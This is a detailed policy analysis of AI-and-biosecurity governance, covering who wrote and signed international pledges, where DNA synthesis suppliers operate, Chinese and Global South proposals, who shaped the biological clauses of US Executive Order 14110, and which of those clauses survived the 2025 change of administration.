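Many of the texts in this debate list the people who wrote, signed or advised on them, so we can count how many scientists from outside the US and Europe took part before asking whether anyone kept them out. A similar count would prove little about people who study past weapons programmes, because there are far fewer of them.

### Who wrote, signed and advised

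The protein designers' pledge, *Community Values, Guiding Principles, and Commitments for the Responsible Development of AI*, lists its signatories and supporters separately. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* names its writers and senior advisers. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* describes an international group of policymakers and experts on AI combined with biology ("AIxBio"). NTI developed its *Statement on Biosecurity Risks* in association with the forum, and 43 people signed it. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out a research agenda for AI safety in general, and the table includes its steering committee for comparison.

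Each person counts once, by the country of their institution. If a list gives two countries for someone, the first one counts. If it gives none, the country comes from the institution's name or location. Anyone whose country remains unclear counts as American or European, so the last two columns are minimums.

| Text or group | People | Outside the US and Europe | Also outside Canada, Australia and New Zealand |
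|---|---|---|---|
| Protein designers' pledge, signatories in April 2025 | 186 | 31 | 19 |
| Protein designers' pledge, supporters | 48 | 7 | 6 |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, writers including the chair | 34 | 4 | 1 |
| International AI Safety Report 2026, senior advisers | 24 | 5 | 4 |
| NTI forum, named members | 19 | 10 | 10 |
| NTI statement, signatories | 43 | 15 | 13 |
| Singapore Consensus, steering committee | 14 | 10 | 8 |

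Under this rule, Wilmot James, a former member of South Africa's parliament who supports the pledge, counts as American because he works at Brown University. So does anyone who trained in China or India and then moved to an American laboratory. Judging whether a low number is unfair also requires knowing how many qualified people work in each region. For protein design, a rough guide is the survey that found AI-enabled biological tools in 76 countries, compared with the 23 where the pledge's signatories work.

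Of those signatories, 101 worked in the US, 54 in Europe and six in China. None worked in India or Africa. Rosetta Commons had announced a year earlier that the first 154 signatories came from 28 countries. The later, longer list covers 28 countries only if supporters are counted, so the earlier figure may have included them. The supporters include five people based in four African countries, three of whom work for the African Society for Laboratory Medicine. Most people signed after others had settled the text. Seven of the ten drafters appear on one of the two lists, six at American institutions and one at a Canadian one.

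The International AI Safety Report has a similar gap between the people who wrote it and those who commented on it. Three of its four writers from outside the US and Europe work in Canada. The fourth, Kwan Yee Ng, works for Concordia AI, an AI safety organisation in China and Singapore. Governments nominated a much broader advisory panel, and 20 of the 29 countries listed are outside Europe, including Brazil, Indonesia, Kenya, Nigeria, the Philippines and Rwanda. But the panel gave "technical feedback only", and the writers decided what to do with it.

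NTI's forum is the exception among the biology groups. More than half its named members work outside the US and Europe, in countries including Argentina, India, Jordan and Nigeria. NTI names only the members who wanted to be listed, so the true share could differ. Eight of the forum's ten named members from outside the US and Europe also signed the statement, and Brian Tse of Concordia AI also sat on the Singapore steering committee. Adding up the rows would therefore overstate the number of people from outside the US and Europe, because some would be counted more than once.

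Some influential texts had no authors or signatories outside the US and Europe, including Sandbrink's article, Baker and Church's editorial, and the June 2026 open letter on screening.

### Where the DNA suppliers are

The companies these texts would affect are spread much more widely. The biosecurity organisation IBBIS has mapped more than 700 companies in 81 countries that provide synthetic DNA or RNA, according to a copy of its map page on Longterm Wiki. That count includes third-party vendors and makers of benchtop machines.

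ChinaTalk puts China's share of suppliers at about 34%. That would be about 240 companies if the figure covers everything on the IBBIS map, but only about 70 if it covers just the roughly 200 companies that sell gene-length DNA. Either way, it is a share of companies, not of the DNA they make. ChinaTalk also estimates that firms with roughly 80% of global capacity already screen voluntarily, so a few large companies matter more than you would expect from the map.

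American buyers have more influence on the synthetic DNA market than American suppliers do. Mehta and Hopkins estimate that the US makes 30–40% of global purchases. They also estimate that American rules could plausibly reduce the risk from about half of global orders, because foreign suppliers would have to comply to sell in the US. They recommend using this influence partly because it doesn't require a treaty.

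This strengthens the complaint about exclusion. NSTM-6 is a funding condition that is also meant to change what suppliers in cities such as Shanghai or Bengaluru do. The people who run those suppliers therefore have a reasonable claim to be heard, even though a government has no obvious duty to consult foreigners about how its own researchers spend public money.

Other countries already have some relevant laws. IBBIS has mapped local policies in more than 60 of them, including export controls and licences for handling pathogens, and finds that over 500 companies need to screen orders to be sure of complying. Zakaria and colleagues find that many suppliers in low- and middle-income countries have no explicit mandate to screen. These findings can both be true, because a law may forbid a company to export a pathogen's genes without requiring it to check orders for them.

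New Zealand has tried to go further than the US with its Gene Technology Bill, which would require private suppliers to screen. Mehta and Hopkins report that the bill has stalled over unrelated provisions on genetically modified organisms.

### What Chinese organisations have proposed

The best-known Chinese contribution, the Tianjin Biosecurity Guidelines of 2021, predates the current debate. The guidelines are ten principles for codes of conduct, meant to prevent the misuse of bioscience without hindering useful research. The InterAcademy Partnership, a global network of science academies, endorsed them, as did a working group of governments and other bodies in the Global Health Security Agenda's *Statement on Importance of Biosafety and Biosecurity* (2024). The statement also repeated a call for countries to develop standardised screening guidance.

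The guidelines came early enough to have influenced every AI biosecurity text since 2023. There is little sign that they influenced US policy, which has relied more on rules about buying DNA than on scientists' codes of conduct. Their influence is easier to find in international documents.

One of these is INHR's *Recommendations to Governments on Mitigating AIxBio Risks* (2025), which cites the guidelines as a useful precedent. INHR, a non-profit with offices in the US and Geneva, runs an unofficial dialogue with the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank. Its working group on AI and biology met in Thailand and the US from May 2024, and later in Geneva and Shanghai. Fourteen organisations endorsed the recommendations. Four are Chinese, including Tianjin University's biosafety centre and a laboratory of the Chinese Academy of Sciences, and others are from India, Russia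 and Guinea.

INHR's 20 recommendations cover screening and AI models. Governments should set screening policies for DNA suppliers, their customers and makers of benchtop machines, possibly including identity checks on customers. They should also require safety evaluations for the most worrying capabilities, and could require a risk assessment before anyone builds a biological AI model. INHR also asks governments to consider limiting open access to the weights of some models trained on large amounts of sensitive biological data. This goes beyond current US policy, and Chinese organisations endorsed it even though many of China's leading models are open. However, INHR asks governments only to consider such limits, and none of the endorsers speaks for the Chinese government.

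Founders Pledge, the donor adviser, paid for the wider dialogue, and the endorsers include Sentinel Bio, IBBIS and the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, so this was not a purely Chinese or Southern initiative. INHR's list is good evidence that specialists in several countries can agree on screening, but weaker evidence of what they would have proposed by themselves.

Chinese companies have had a more direct part in screening. GenScript, a founder of the IGSC, is one of the suppliers that ChinaTalk counts as China-linked. BGI, a large Chinese genomics company, joined through its subsidiary BGI Bio-Solutions in 2017, and Mehta and Hopkins say that Tsingke Biotech also takes part. American companies lead the group, but GenScript contributed to the industry's common protocol fourteen years before Executive Order 14110, a larger role than any Chinese scientist is known to have had.

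China has no compulsory national screening. ChinaTalk says parts of the country's Biosecurity Law could be read as calling for it, and reports that Chinese researchers increasingly raise the subject. It also argues that China has stronger reasons than the US to want screening, because leading Chinese models do about as well as Western ones on tests of biological knowledge that could be misused but have much weaker safeguards, and more of China's models are open. It adds that China could check customers more easily, since it already verifies the identity of most of its population. ChinaTalk is an outside commentator, and Beijing may see China's interests differently.

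### Is biology on the US–China agenda?

ChinaTalk wanted synthesis screening on the agenda for AI talks between the two governments. It argued that screening differs from arms control, where a country that limits itself while its rival cheats ends up weaker, so each has to verify what the other does. A country benefits from screening its own orders whatever the other does. Each could therefore act alone, show the other what it had done, and build some trust in the process.

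According to Axios, the US announced a channel for reporting AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" in September 2026, after a summit between Presidents Trump and Xi. The next exchange was due by November. The channel could be used to warn of a biological threat, but ChinaTalk's argument is not evidence that either government has taken up screening.

Information about customers would be harder to share than screening methods. Mehta and Hopkins warn that mistrust between the two countries can stop suppliers from telling each other about suspicious orders, even though a buyer turned away by one company may try another. They cite an illegal laboratory near Las Vegas, run by Chinese nationals, which led to calls for tighter measures specifically against Chinese suppliers.

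Unofficial contacts have gone further. NTI and Concordia AI have launched a working group on testing AI models for biological capabilities, according to a headline on NTI's *International Experts Urge Collective Action to Address Emerging AIxBio Risks*. If Chinese and American developers tested for the same things, each could more easily judge the other's safety claims.

### What other countries ask for

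Outside China, those who ask to take part often ask for resources too. India's technology minister, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wrote in a foreword to the International AI Safety Report that safety for India and the Global South was closely tied to inclusion and to how ready institutions were. He called for responsible openness of models and fair access to computing power and data. The report makes no policy recommendations, so his requests could appear in it without being adopted.

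Participants in the first meeting of NTI's forum also wanted countries without advanced AI to be involved. According to NTI, one said that the benefits of AI would take investment, whereas "the risks will come for free". A country with few laboratories could suffer from a pandemic that a model built elsewhere helped to start, and gain little from the vaccines that such models help to design.

These concerns have had little effect on the texts, even those with many international signatories. NTI's statement has signatories from Nigeria's national biotechnology agency and the Indian Institute of Science, but it calls for governance mechanisms and technical guardrails rather than laboratory funding, access to models or a share of the benefits. The protein designers promised to work towards fairer participation in research and its benefits, but only in their statement of values, and none of their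 ten commitments is mainly about this. INHR's recommendations come closer to addressing the concerns because they begin with education and training, but they leave each government to pay for its own.

African institutions, as opposed to individuals who work at them, are especially hard to find. Nicaise Ndembi of the Africa Centres for Disease Control and Prevention (Africa CDC), the African Union's public health agency, supports the designers' pledge, but one official's support does not commit the agency or show its position.

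Scientists from smaller countries have had more prominent roles in discussions of the Biological Weapons Convention. IAP (2024), the InterAcademy Partnership's report on a meeting in Trieste, says that participants considered how AI might affect biosecurity and international cooperation. The vice-chairs and rapporteurs included people from Uganda, Trinidad and Tobago, Iran and Argentina. INHR wants the convention to have a permanent source of scientific advice on AI and other new technologies. If the convention's member states created one, scientists from such countries would have a regular place in the debate.

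### Exclusion, rivalry or other priorities

NTI's *AI Bio Global Forum Structure and Goals White Paper* (2024) says that "a handful of mostly western countries" led efforts to govern AI, and that there had been no international platform for biosecurity risks from AI. This fits the view that scientists elsewhere were left out because nobody invited them. When NTI did invite people from other regions, they made up more than half of its published list, so a shortage of qualified people can't be the whole explanation.

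The invitations also came late. The forum first met in 2024, after Executive Order 14110, and the white paper appeared in July, after the White House had published its screening framework. The forum's members can't have influenced the original order or framework through the forum. They could have influenced later policy, but by the time INHR published its recommendations in December 2025, the Trump administration had already decided to keep screening as a funding condition.

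None of this shows that anyone deliberately kept foreign scientists out, since an organiser in Seattle or Washington who invites people they already know will end up with a mostly American list. Mehta and Hopkins describe something similar among governments, attributing the spread of screening policy partly to informal networks of officials. They think these networks help explain why New Zealand acted and why China and India, large markets with weaker diplomatic ties to the US on this subject, have no such policy. But three adopters or would-be adopters are little evidence for a theory, especially as New Zealand's bill has stalled.

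Security rivalry explains the absence of Chinese scientists better than the absence of scientists from anywhere else. Under the July 2026 US policy on high-risk research, the same computational work on a protein can be exempt or covered depending on whether an "entity of concern" takes part. American biosecurity policy therefore treats a scientist at such an entity as a risk to be controlled. A government that suspects an institution of helping a rival's weapons programme is unlikely to ask it to help write the rule. But rivalry doesn't explain why scientists from Ghana or Brazil were left out.

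Cooperation is possible despite rivalry. Eight of the 14 members of the Singapore Consensus steering committee work at institutions in China or Singapore, and the committee also includes Americans from Berkeley and the Frontier Model Forum. But the committee was agreeing on research priorities, which is easier than agreeing on rules for DNA suppliers, and its members were not negotiating for their governments.

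Some governments may also have priorities other than preventing misuse. The International AI Safety Report estimates that fewer than 10% of people use AI across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America, so officials there may put access ahead of misuse. China has often complained more broadly about who governs AI. The *Chair's Statement of the 2026 World Artificial Intelligence Conference* (Jiemian, 2026) calls for joint action against terrorist misuse, but with the United Nations in the central role. An initiative reported by Xinhua Silk Road calls for all countries to take part equally and condemns exclusive "small circles". A government with that view might agree with everything in a screening standard and still object because it was written in Washington.

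Wider consultation might not have changed screening policy much, since the Chinese, Indian and Guinean endorsers of INHR's text supported measures that Western specialists had long wanted. It might have had more effect on training, scientific advice to the Biological Weapons Convention and limits on open models, which INHR also recommended and which American policy has mostly not addressed. But INHR's endorsers are a selected group, since scientists who thought synthesis screening was a distraction from the diseases they already face would have had little reason to sign.

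## Who shaped the biological provisions of Executive Order 14110

President Biden signed Executive Order 14110 on 30 October 2023, before NTI's forum or INHR's working group had met, so anyone who influenced it did so through other channels. Its biological provisions range from a definition of dangerous AI models to a condition on buying DNA with federal research money. President Trump revoked all of them on 20 January 2025, as *President Trump Revokes Biden Administration’s AI EO* (2025) notes. The provisions have such different histories that they can't be credited to a single author. Some of the ideas were nearly two decades old, and the source of one important number is unknown.

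### What AI developers had to report

The order, *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Federal Register, 2023), defined a "dual-use foundation model" as one that is trained on broad data, has at least tens of billions of parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) and works in many contexts. The model must also perform well, or be easily modified to perform well, at tasks that pose a serious risk to security or public health. The order's first example is a model that makes it much easier for non-experts to "design, synthesize, acquire, or use" biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapons.

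A model met the definition even if its developer added safeguards. Paul Scharre explained in CNAS's annotated copy of the order (2023) that people can easily train safeguards away, and that modifying a model may cost only a few hundred dollars.

The wording about non-experts is hard to attribute to any one person because so many people had voiced that worry by then. Amodei had raised it with senators in July. Jason Matheny of RAND had warned a Senate subcommittee in April that large models could help to develop "very capable biological weapons", according to FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023).

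The definition mattered because companies developing models that met it would have to report to the government. Biden imposed this requirement under the Defense Production Act, which gives presidents powers over industry for national defence. The order gave the Secretary of Commerce 90 days to require companies to report their plans for training such models, their protections against theft and their safety test results. Until NIST wrote guidance on testing, the results had to include any tests of whether a model made it easier for non-state actors to develop, acquire and use biological weapons.

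A company that had run no such tests had no results to hand over. The duty therefore gave the government a right to see the companies' research but did not require them to do more. This was close to what seven companies had volunteered in July 2023, and it fell short of the compulsory testing that Amodei wanted.

Commerce could later write its own criteria for which models to cover. Until then, the duty applied to models trained with more than 10^26 operations (single calculations, such as multiplying two numbers), or more than 10^23 if the training data was mainly biological sequences. The 10^26 threshold was meant for future models. Alstott (2023), in *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, described it as several times more than any earlier AI system had used.

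### The biological threshold

The order's only duty aimed specifically at developers of biological AI models applied above the 10^23 threshold. That threshold was a thousand times lower than the general one, presumably because biological models use much less computing power and the general threshold would have missed them.

The order separately required owners to report computing clusters that could theoretically perform 10^20 operations per second. Running at full speed, the smallest such cluster would reach the general threshold of 10^26 operations in about 12 days and the biological threshold of 10^23 in about 17 minutes. Real training is slower, but a developer of a biological model could still cross the biological threshold on a much smaller cluster that nobody had to report.

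A common rule of thumb helps to show which models the threshold would have caught:

Training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × units of training data

Evo 2 was trained on about nine trillion letters of DNA, each counted as one unit. A model trained on that much data would cross the threshold at 10^23 ÷ (6 × 9 × 10^12), or about 1.9 billion parameters. The largest version of Evo 2 has 40 billion parameters, which puts it at more than twenty times the threshold.

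The wording could also have exempted other models from the biological threshold. RFdiffusion was trained on protein structures, so its training data might not have counted as mainly "biological sequence data", however much computing power its developers used. A developer that trained one model on DNA and even more ordinary text could have argued that the general threshold applied.

The threshold also fitted badly with the rest of the order. A DNA model with two billion parameters could cross 10^23 and still be far too small and specialised to meet the definition of a dual-use foundation model. The interim rule applied to "any model" above the thresholds, which suggests it covered such models anyway. But only "companies" had to report models, whereas individuals and other organisations also had to report clusters. A university lab or a non-profit such as the Arc Institute could have argued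 that it had no models to report. Many developers of biological AI models are not companies, so this was a large potential gap.

These inconsistencies make the threshold look like a late addition or a placeholder for Commerce to replace, but neither explanation identifies who wrote it. In testimony six weeks before the order, Alstott recommended 10^26 but did not mention a lower figure for biology. The Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security is a natural candidate because its specialists wanted more oversight of these models. Axios' *AI biosecurity concerns prompt call for national rules* (2024) reports that the center's deputy director, Anita Cicero, and her co-authors wanted governments to assess a model before its release if its training data was especially sensitive or included a large amount of biological data. They published this recommendation ten months after the order, so it shows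 that they agreed with the threshold's purpose, but not that they proposed it.

Developers of biological models seem to have said little in public about the threshold itself. Baker and Church's warning about overly restrictive AI regulation came three months after the order and was more general. Oliver Crook, the Oxford protein researcher, proposed using the order's coverage to decide which projects needed review, so he apparently found it useful. If protein designers had been powerful enough to keep regulation off their models, the order would probably not have included the threshold. Its inclusion counts against the third rival answer, at least for October 2023, although a duty to report is a mild form of regulation.

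A year after the order, the government was still working out how to deal with these models. In October 2024, the Federal Register's *Safety Considerations for Chemical and/or Biological AI Models* (2024) listed protein design tools, viral vector design tools, genome assembly tools and autonomous experimental platforms among the systems whose risks needed to be understood and reduced. Many of these would not have met the order's requirement that a model be trained mainly on biological sequences.

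### RAND's part in the drafting

In December 2023, Politico reported that RAND had played a key role in the order. Senator Ted Cruz repeated the main claims in a Senate Commerce Committee (2024) letter to Matheny, RAND's president. According to the letter, Matheny had acknowledged days before the signing that RAND helped the White House draft the order. Politico had also reported that RAND's senior information scientist (Alstott's title) and several colleagues supplied "substantial" written drafts and were particularly involved in Section 4. The letter cites both Politico and an article by RAND's own experts for these claims.

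A RAND spokesperson gave a more modest account, saying that RAND had provided initial recommendations for some provisions. DailyAI's *AI think-tank RAND played a key role in drafting Biden’s Executive Order* (2023) quotes another statement, in which spokesman Jeffrey Hiday described RAND's job as doing research and sharing it with policymakers. The accounts could both be true, because an initial recommendation can be a long written draft. The important question is how much of RAND's text survived, which only the drafts could show.

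Section 4 contains nearly all the biological provisions, but it also covers cybersecurity, critical infrastructure and labels for AI-generated images. DailyAI's summary of the Politico story mentions the reporting requirements but no biological clause. So the story is good evidence that RAND helped write this part of the order, but not that it wrote the rules on DNA or the biological threshold.

Cruz is also a hostile source. In his letter, he presents the order as part of a plan to control speech and calls Open Philanthropy the charitable arm of AI companies, though most of its money comes from Moskovitz and Tuna. Anyone can check his claim that the order "captures all six" of the recommendations in Alstott's testimony, because both texts are public.

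| Alstott's recommendation, 19 September 2023 | Closest provision in Section 4 | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Report clusters of more than about 10,000 advanced chips, secure them and check who runs very large computations | Owners report large clusters; cloud companies check foreign customers | A security standard for clusters, and checks on American customers |
| Make developers protect models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Developers report their protections, at the same threshold | A duty to meet any standard |
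| Have independent assessors review these models, and possibly delay unsafe ones | Developers report their own test results | The assessors and the power to delay |
| Create a safe harbour for sharing safety problems | None | The whole recommendation |
| Make DNA suppliers and makers of synthesis machines check their customers | Customer checks in the screening framework | A duty on suppliers whose customers have no federal money |
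| Screen DNA above a minimum length, for example 50 base pairs | Sequence checks in the screening framework | A minimum length, and a duty on all suppliers |

The order covered most of the subjects Alstott raised but weakened nearly all of his recommendations. It left out the strictest one, independent review with a possible delay, much as Congress had ignored his earlier licensing proposal.

The 10^26 threshold is the best match because the same specific number appears in both texts. But Alstott may already have been working on the order when he testified. If so, he could have put the number in the draft himself, which would be influence, or learned it from officials and repeated it to senators, which would only be access. The match still connects him to this clause more closely than anyone else. The 50-base-pair figure is much weaker evidence, because commenters had been asking HHS for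 a similar one since 2020.

Earlier government jobs explain RAND's access. Before joining RAND, Alstott had worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP) and the National Security Council. Matheny (2023) told senators in *Artificial Intelligence* that he had, too. The order put the heads of these two bodies in charge of much of its biological work. Alstott had also handled biosecurity, among other subjects, as a programme manager at an intelligence research agency, so he could count as a biosecurity specialist as well as a think tank researcher.

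RAND's role supports the philanthropic explanation. Open Philanthropy's *RAND Corporation — Emerging Technology Initiatives* (2023) records a $10.5 million gift to RAND in the month Biden signed the order. But RAND also had a link to a frontier AI company. Cruz's letter cites an Anthropic announcement from 19 September 2023, the day Alstott testified, that names Matheny as one of the five members of the trust that oversees the company. None of this shows that Anthropic or Open Philanthropy suggested a clause, but the Anthropic link makes it harder to attribute RAND's part in the drafting to philanthropy alone.

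Later accounts by officials add little. Ben Buchanan, who helped write AI policy in the Biden White House, told the Washington Examiner in 2026 that he had taken leave from Georgetown to keep the US ahead of China and make AI safe, but he did not discuss who wrote the biological provisions.

### The studies and the data reviews

Biden gave the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) 180 days to assess how AI could help someone make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. DHS had to identify which types of model posed a risk and recommend ways to regulate their training, release or use, including mandatory safety evaluations. This was the order's most direct route to restricting models, but it led only to a report for the president.

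The earliest known request for action of this kind came from Anna Eshoo, a Democratic congresswoman from California. On 18 October 2022, she urged the national security adviser and OSTP to address the risks that AI posed to biosecurity, according to DataGuidance's *USA*. She wrote six weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the order later gave both offices major roles. Her letter came early enough and reached the right people to have influenced the order, but proving that it did would require an internal memo or a draft that cited it.

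Eshoo also introduced a bill with Dan Crenshaw, a Texas Republican. In a statement reproduced in Vote Smart's *Reps Eshoo, Crenshaw Introduce Bill to Address AI Threats on Biosecurity*, she said the bill would make sure Congress understood the new threats. The DHS report had a similar purpose, but officials probably didn't need outside advice to order a report on a danger they didn't understand.

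Government officials may not have needed much persuading about the biological risks of AI. In its 2023 threat assessment, quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Artificial Intelligence in the Biological Sciences*, the US intelligence community said AI and biotechnology were spreading "faster than companies and governments can shape norms". Intelligence agencies were therefore a possible source of these clauses, and any advice they gave the White House would have left few public traces.

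The order required DHS, where appropriate, to consult experts from private AI laboratories for its report, along with academics, the Department of Energy and outside model evaluators. The Department of Energy also had to consult AI laboratories as it built tools to test whether models could produce biological threats. These clauses guaranteed the companies some access after the signing, but they don't show that the companies had asked for it.

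The order gave the Defense Department 120 days to contract with the National Academies for a study of how AI could increase biological risks and how it could reduce them. The Academies also had to consider the security implications of training AI on data that the government held or paid for, especially data on pathogens. No earlier proposal for this particular study is known. Protein designers later had a large role in writing the report, but that doesn't show who wanted the study.

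A separate clause on federal data has received less attention, though it could have limited the data available to developers for training AI. A council of federal data officers had 270 days to write guidelines for finding government data that could help someone make weapons if released. Agencies then had 180 days to review their data and address the most serious risks, including the risk of its use in training AI. The clause would have covered only data the government controlled, so developers could still have used other public databases. The source of this clause is also unknown.

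### The screening clauses

The order justified synthesis screening by warning that AI could substantially increase the misuse of synthetic DNA and RNA. The measures themselves were mostly familiar, and came in four steps:

1. OSTP had 180 days to write a framework that encouraged suppliers to screen orders and customers.
2. NIST had the same 180 days to start working with industry on technical standards, including how to manage databases of dangerous sequences.
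3. Agencies that fund life sciences research then had 180 days to make their grantees buy only from suppliers that followed the framework.
4. DHS had to develop stress tests of suppliers' screening within 180 days of the framework, and then report on the results every year.

The framework was therefore voluntary for suppliers that could do without federally funded customers. The funding condition had force because few large suppliers could give up those customers.

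Biosecurity specialists and gene synthesis companies have the strongest claim to having shaped the content of these clauses. The order required OSTP to incorporate existing government guidance where appropriate, and HHS had published its revised guidance only 17 days earlier. This requirement shows how years of work by specialists and suppliers could enter the new framework. Some details were older, such as reporting suspicious activity to law enforcement, which George Church proposed in 2004.

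Several others wanted screening in 2023. In July, the Institute for Progress warned OSTP in its comment *How AI Can Help Prevent Biosecurity Disasters* that AI could help people get around the government's list of dangerous pathogens. The order asked OSTP for a continuing process to identify risky sequences, which would help with that problem. But critics had been complaining about reliance on the list since HHS's first draft guidance, so the Institute deserves little of the credit for this provision.

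Senator Edward Markey claimed some of the credit for Congress, saying that the order advanced measures from the Securing Gene Synthesis Act, his bill with Eshoo. His statement appears in the Office of Congresswoman Julia Brownley's *Brownley Leads Bipartisan Bicameral Effort to Establish Biosecurity Guardrails in DNA Research*. He also said he would keep trying to pass the bill, so he evidently thought the order had not gone far enough.

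It is still unclear who got the funding condition adopted. It was not among Alstott's recommendations, which would have applied to all suppliers. The simplest explanation is that a president can attach conditions to research grants without waiting for Congress, whereas a general duty on DNA suppliers would probably need a new law. The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity had already recommended the condition in 2006, so the idea was available when the White House wanted something it could do quickly. Anyone drafting the order could have proposed it, including an official with no connection to the groups that now claim credit.

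No earlier proposal for the DHS stress tests is known, though the idea is obvious. The order let suppliers qualify by attesting that they followed the framework, and without tests nobody would know whether the attestation was true. Esvelt's experiment with disguised influenza DNA showed what a stress test might find, but it came about six months after the order, too late to have inspired the clause.

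### How officials wrote the April 2024 framework

OSTP published the framework on 29 April 2024, the first working day after its deadline. The order had already set out how the policy would work, including the funding condition. OSTP still had to decide which sequences the policy covered, what suppliers had to do about them and how they would show they had done it.

The order named eight departments and offices for OSTP to consult, including HHS, Defense, Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. It named no outside organisation, although a general clause directed agencies to consider the views of industry, academics and civil society where feasible. NIST, however, had to consult industry on its technical work.

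NIST's consultation workshops began in April, the month the framework came out, so suppliers can have had little influence on the first version through them. The workshops were early enough to affect the narrower definition of a sequence of concern that OSTP adopted in September. If suppliers and specialists shaped the April text, they probably did so through the HHS guidance or private contacts with officials.

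Members of Congress also wrote a letter about screening that April (Office of Congresswoman Julia Brownley, 2024). It cites the AI companies' voluntary commitments, a RAND study of biological attacks and a paper on whether chatbots could widen access to dangerous biotechnology. By then, politicians were drawing on both companies and think tanks to support a policy that biosecurity specialists had developed. The letter came too late to affect the order, and probably too late to affect the first version of the framework.

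In *Avoiding a Cautionary Tale*, his testimony to a subcommittee chaired by Markey, Inglesby (2023) called the order a strong foundation nine days after Biden signed it. He also urged senators to put strong governance of the most serious biological risks from AI high on their agenda, which suggests that he wanted Congress to do more. His support for the order is not evidence that his center helped to write it.

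### The evidence for each clause

No biological clause in the order has a publicly documented author. The general reporting duty comes closest, because there are both accounts of RAND's drafting and a specific number from Alstott. The order's text shows that the screening framework uses existing guidance, but not who wrote the clause. The other attributions rest on resemblance to earlier proposals, and several clauses have no earlier proposal to compare them with.

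In the table, "Section 4 only" means that reports of RAND's drafting cover Section 4 of the order but don't mention the clause. The last column shows how strong the evidence is for crediting anyone with the clause.

| Clause | Earliest known proposal | Other backers | Direct evidence about drafting | Confidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Definition that names biological weapons | No earlier wording known; Eshoo raised the general risk in October 2022 | Matheny and Amodei warned of the same danger | None; the definition is in Section 3 | Low |
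| Reporting above 10^26 operations | Alstott, September 2023, for the number | Amodei wanted compulsory testing | RAND drafts for Section 4, as Politico reported | Moderate, for RAND |
| Reporting above 10^23 operations for biological models | None known | Johns Hopkins specialists wanted such models evaluated, but published this later | Section 4 only; missing from Alstott's list | None |
| DHS risk report | Eshoo, October 2022, for action on the risk | Crenshaw | Section 4 only | Low |
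| National Academies study | None known | None known | Section 4 only | None |
| Security reviews of federal data | None known | None known | Section 4 only | None |
| Screening framework | Church, 2004, for screening; the advisory board, 2006, for common standards | HHS, suppliers, Markey, Eshoo, Alstott | Order tells OSTP to use existing guidance; RAND drafts for Section 4 | High for specialists and suppliers on content; low on who got it into the order |
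| Funding condition | The advisory board, 2006 | Carter and Friedman, 2015 | Section 4 only; missing from Alstott's list | High for the origin of the idea; low on who got it adopted |
| Stress tests of screening | None known | Outside specialists supported testing later | Section 4 only | None |

Cruz asked RAND to explain its role in detail by 27 September 2024 and to identify everyone there who had advised the government on the order. A full answer could show which clauses RAND worked on. White House drafts would be even more useful, because they could show who added the 10^23 threshold and when. The public can generally start requesting a president's records five years after he leaves office, which for Biden means January 2030.

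## Which provisions survived the 2025 change of US administration

Until Biden's records open, one way to test who supported each clause of Executive Order 14110 is to check what happened to it after he left office. President Trump revoked the order on his first day, and the White House officials whom RAND had helped lost their influence over policy. Clauses that depended on RAND's contacts with those officials should have disappeared, so any that came back must have had other support, perhaps from a senator, a DNA supplier or a civil servant who still had the old text.

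All the clauses on synthetic DNA returned in some form, but the reporting duties on AI developers did not. The table's information on the unfinished screening work comes from Epstein and colleagues.

| Clause in Executive Order 14110 | Fate | Detail |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting above 10^26 operations, and the definition that named biological weapons | Dropped | The government still tests some models, by agreement with the companies |
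| Reporting above 10^23 operations for biological models | Dropped | No known successor |
| Homeland Security risk report | Completed | The department reported in 2024 |
| National Academies study | Completed | Came out two months after the revocation |
| Security reviews of federal data | Probably lapsed | If the guidelines came out on time, agencies had until 22 January 2025, two days after the revocation |
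| Screening framework | Renewed and strengthened | NSTM-6 replaced it in November 2026 |
| Technical standards for screening | Unfinished, then renewed | NIST had not issued them by the revocation; NSTM-6 gives it the job again |
| Funding condition | Renewed and strengthened | Now has penalties attached |
| Stress tests of screening | Unfinished, then renewed | The job moved from Homeland Security to NIST |

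Trump revoked the whole order at once and had little sympathy for regulating AI developers, so he would probably have dropped the general reporting duty whoever had written it. Its disappearance is therefore only weak evidence that it had depended on RAND's access to the Biden White House, even though its link to RAND was the best documented.

Government testing of frontier models survived because it never depended on the reporting duty. OpenAI and Anthropic had agreed to it voluntarily in August 2024, and the AI Safety Institute continued the work after it was renamed CAISI. No similar agreement is known for biological AI models, so there appears to have been no voluntary testing to fall back on when the 10^23 reporting threshold was revoked.

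### Screening in the gain-of-function order

The 2024 screening framework stayed in place after the order that created it was revoked, but its future became uncertain on 5 May 2025, when Trump signed Executive Order 14292, *Improving the Safety and Security of Biological Research* (White House, 2025). The order mainly concerns gain-of-function research, meaning experiments that make a pathogen more harmful or help it spread, and does not mention AI. In it, Trump accuses the Biden administration of overseeing this work too loosely and of funding research in China.

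One subsection on DNA gave the White House science office (OSTP) 90 days to revise or replace the 2024 framework, and required agencies that fund life sciences research to ensure that buyers use suppliers that follow the new version. Both presidents' orders call for a framework that encourages "providers of synthetic nucleic acid sequences to implement comprehensive, scalable, and verifiable" screening. A match that long is very unlikely to be a coincidence. Whoever wrote the clause was working from Biden's order or a document that quoted it, which suggests that the writer already knew screening policy.

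The reason given for screening had changed, though, as Kingdon's theory would predict. Biden's order justified it by the risk that AI would help people misuse synthetic DNA. In May 2025 screening became part of a campaign against risky laboratory research, and two months later the AI Action Plan again treated it as an AI safeguard.

Screening and limits on gain-of-function research often had different supporters. NTI's *Executive Order on Safety and Security in Biological Research Holds Promise* welcomed the order's screening clause but warned that the order also threatened research that protects Americans from biological threats. Gigi Gronvall, who had testified for compulsory screening in 2021, later criticised the research policy that came out of the order. Screening's usual advocates are therefore unlikely to have been behind the order as a whole. More probably, they or a sympathetic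 official got the screening clause into an order that other people were writing.

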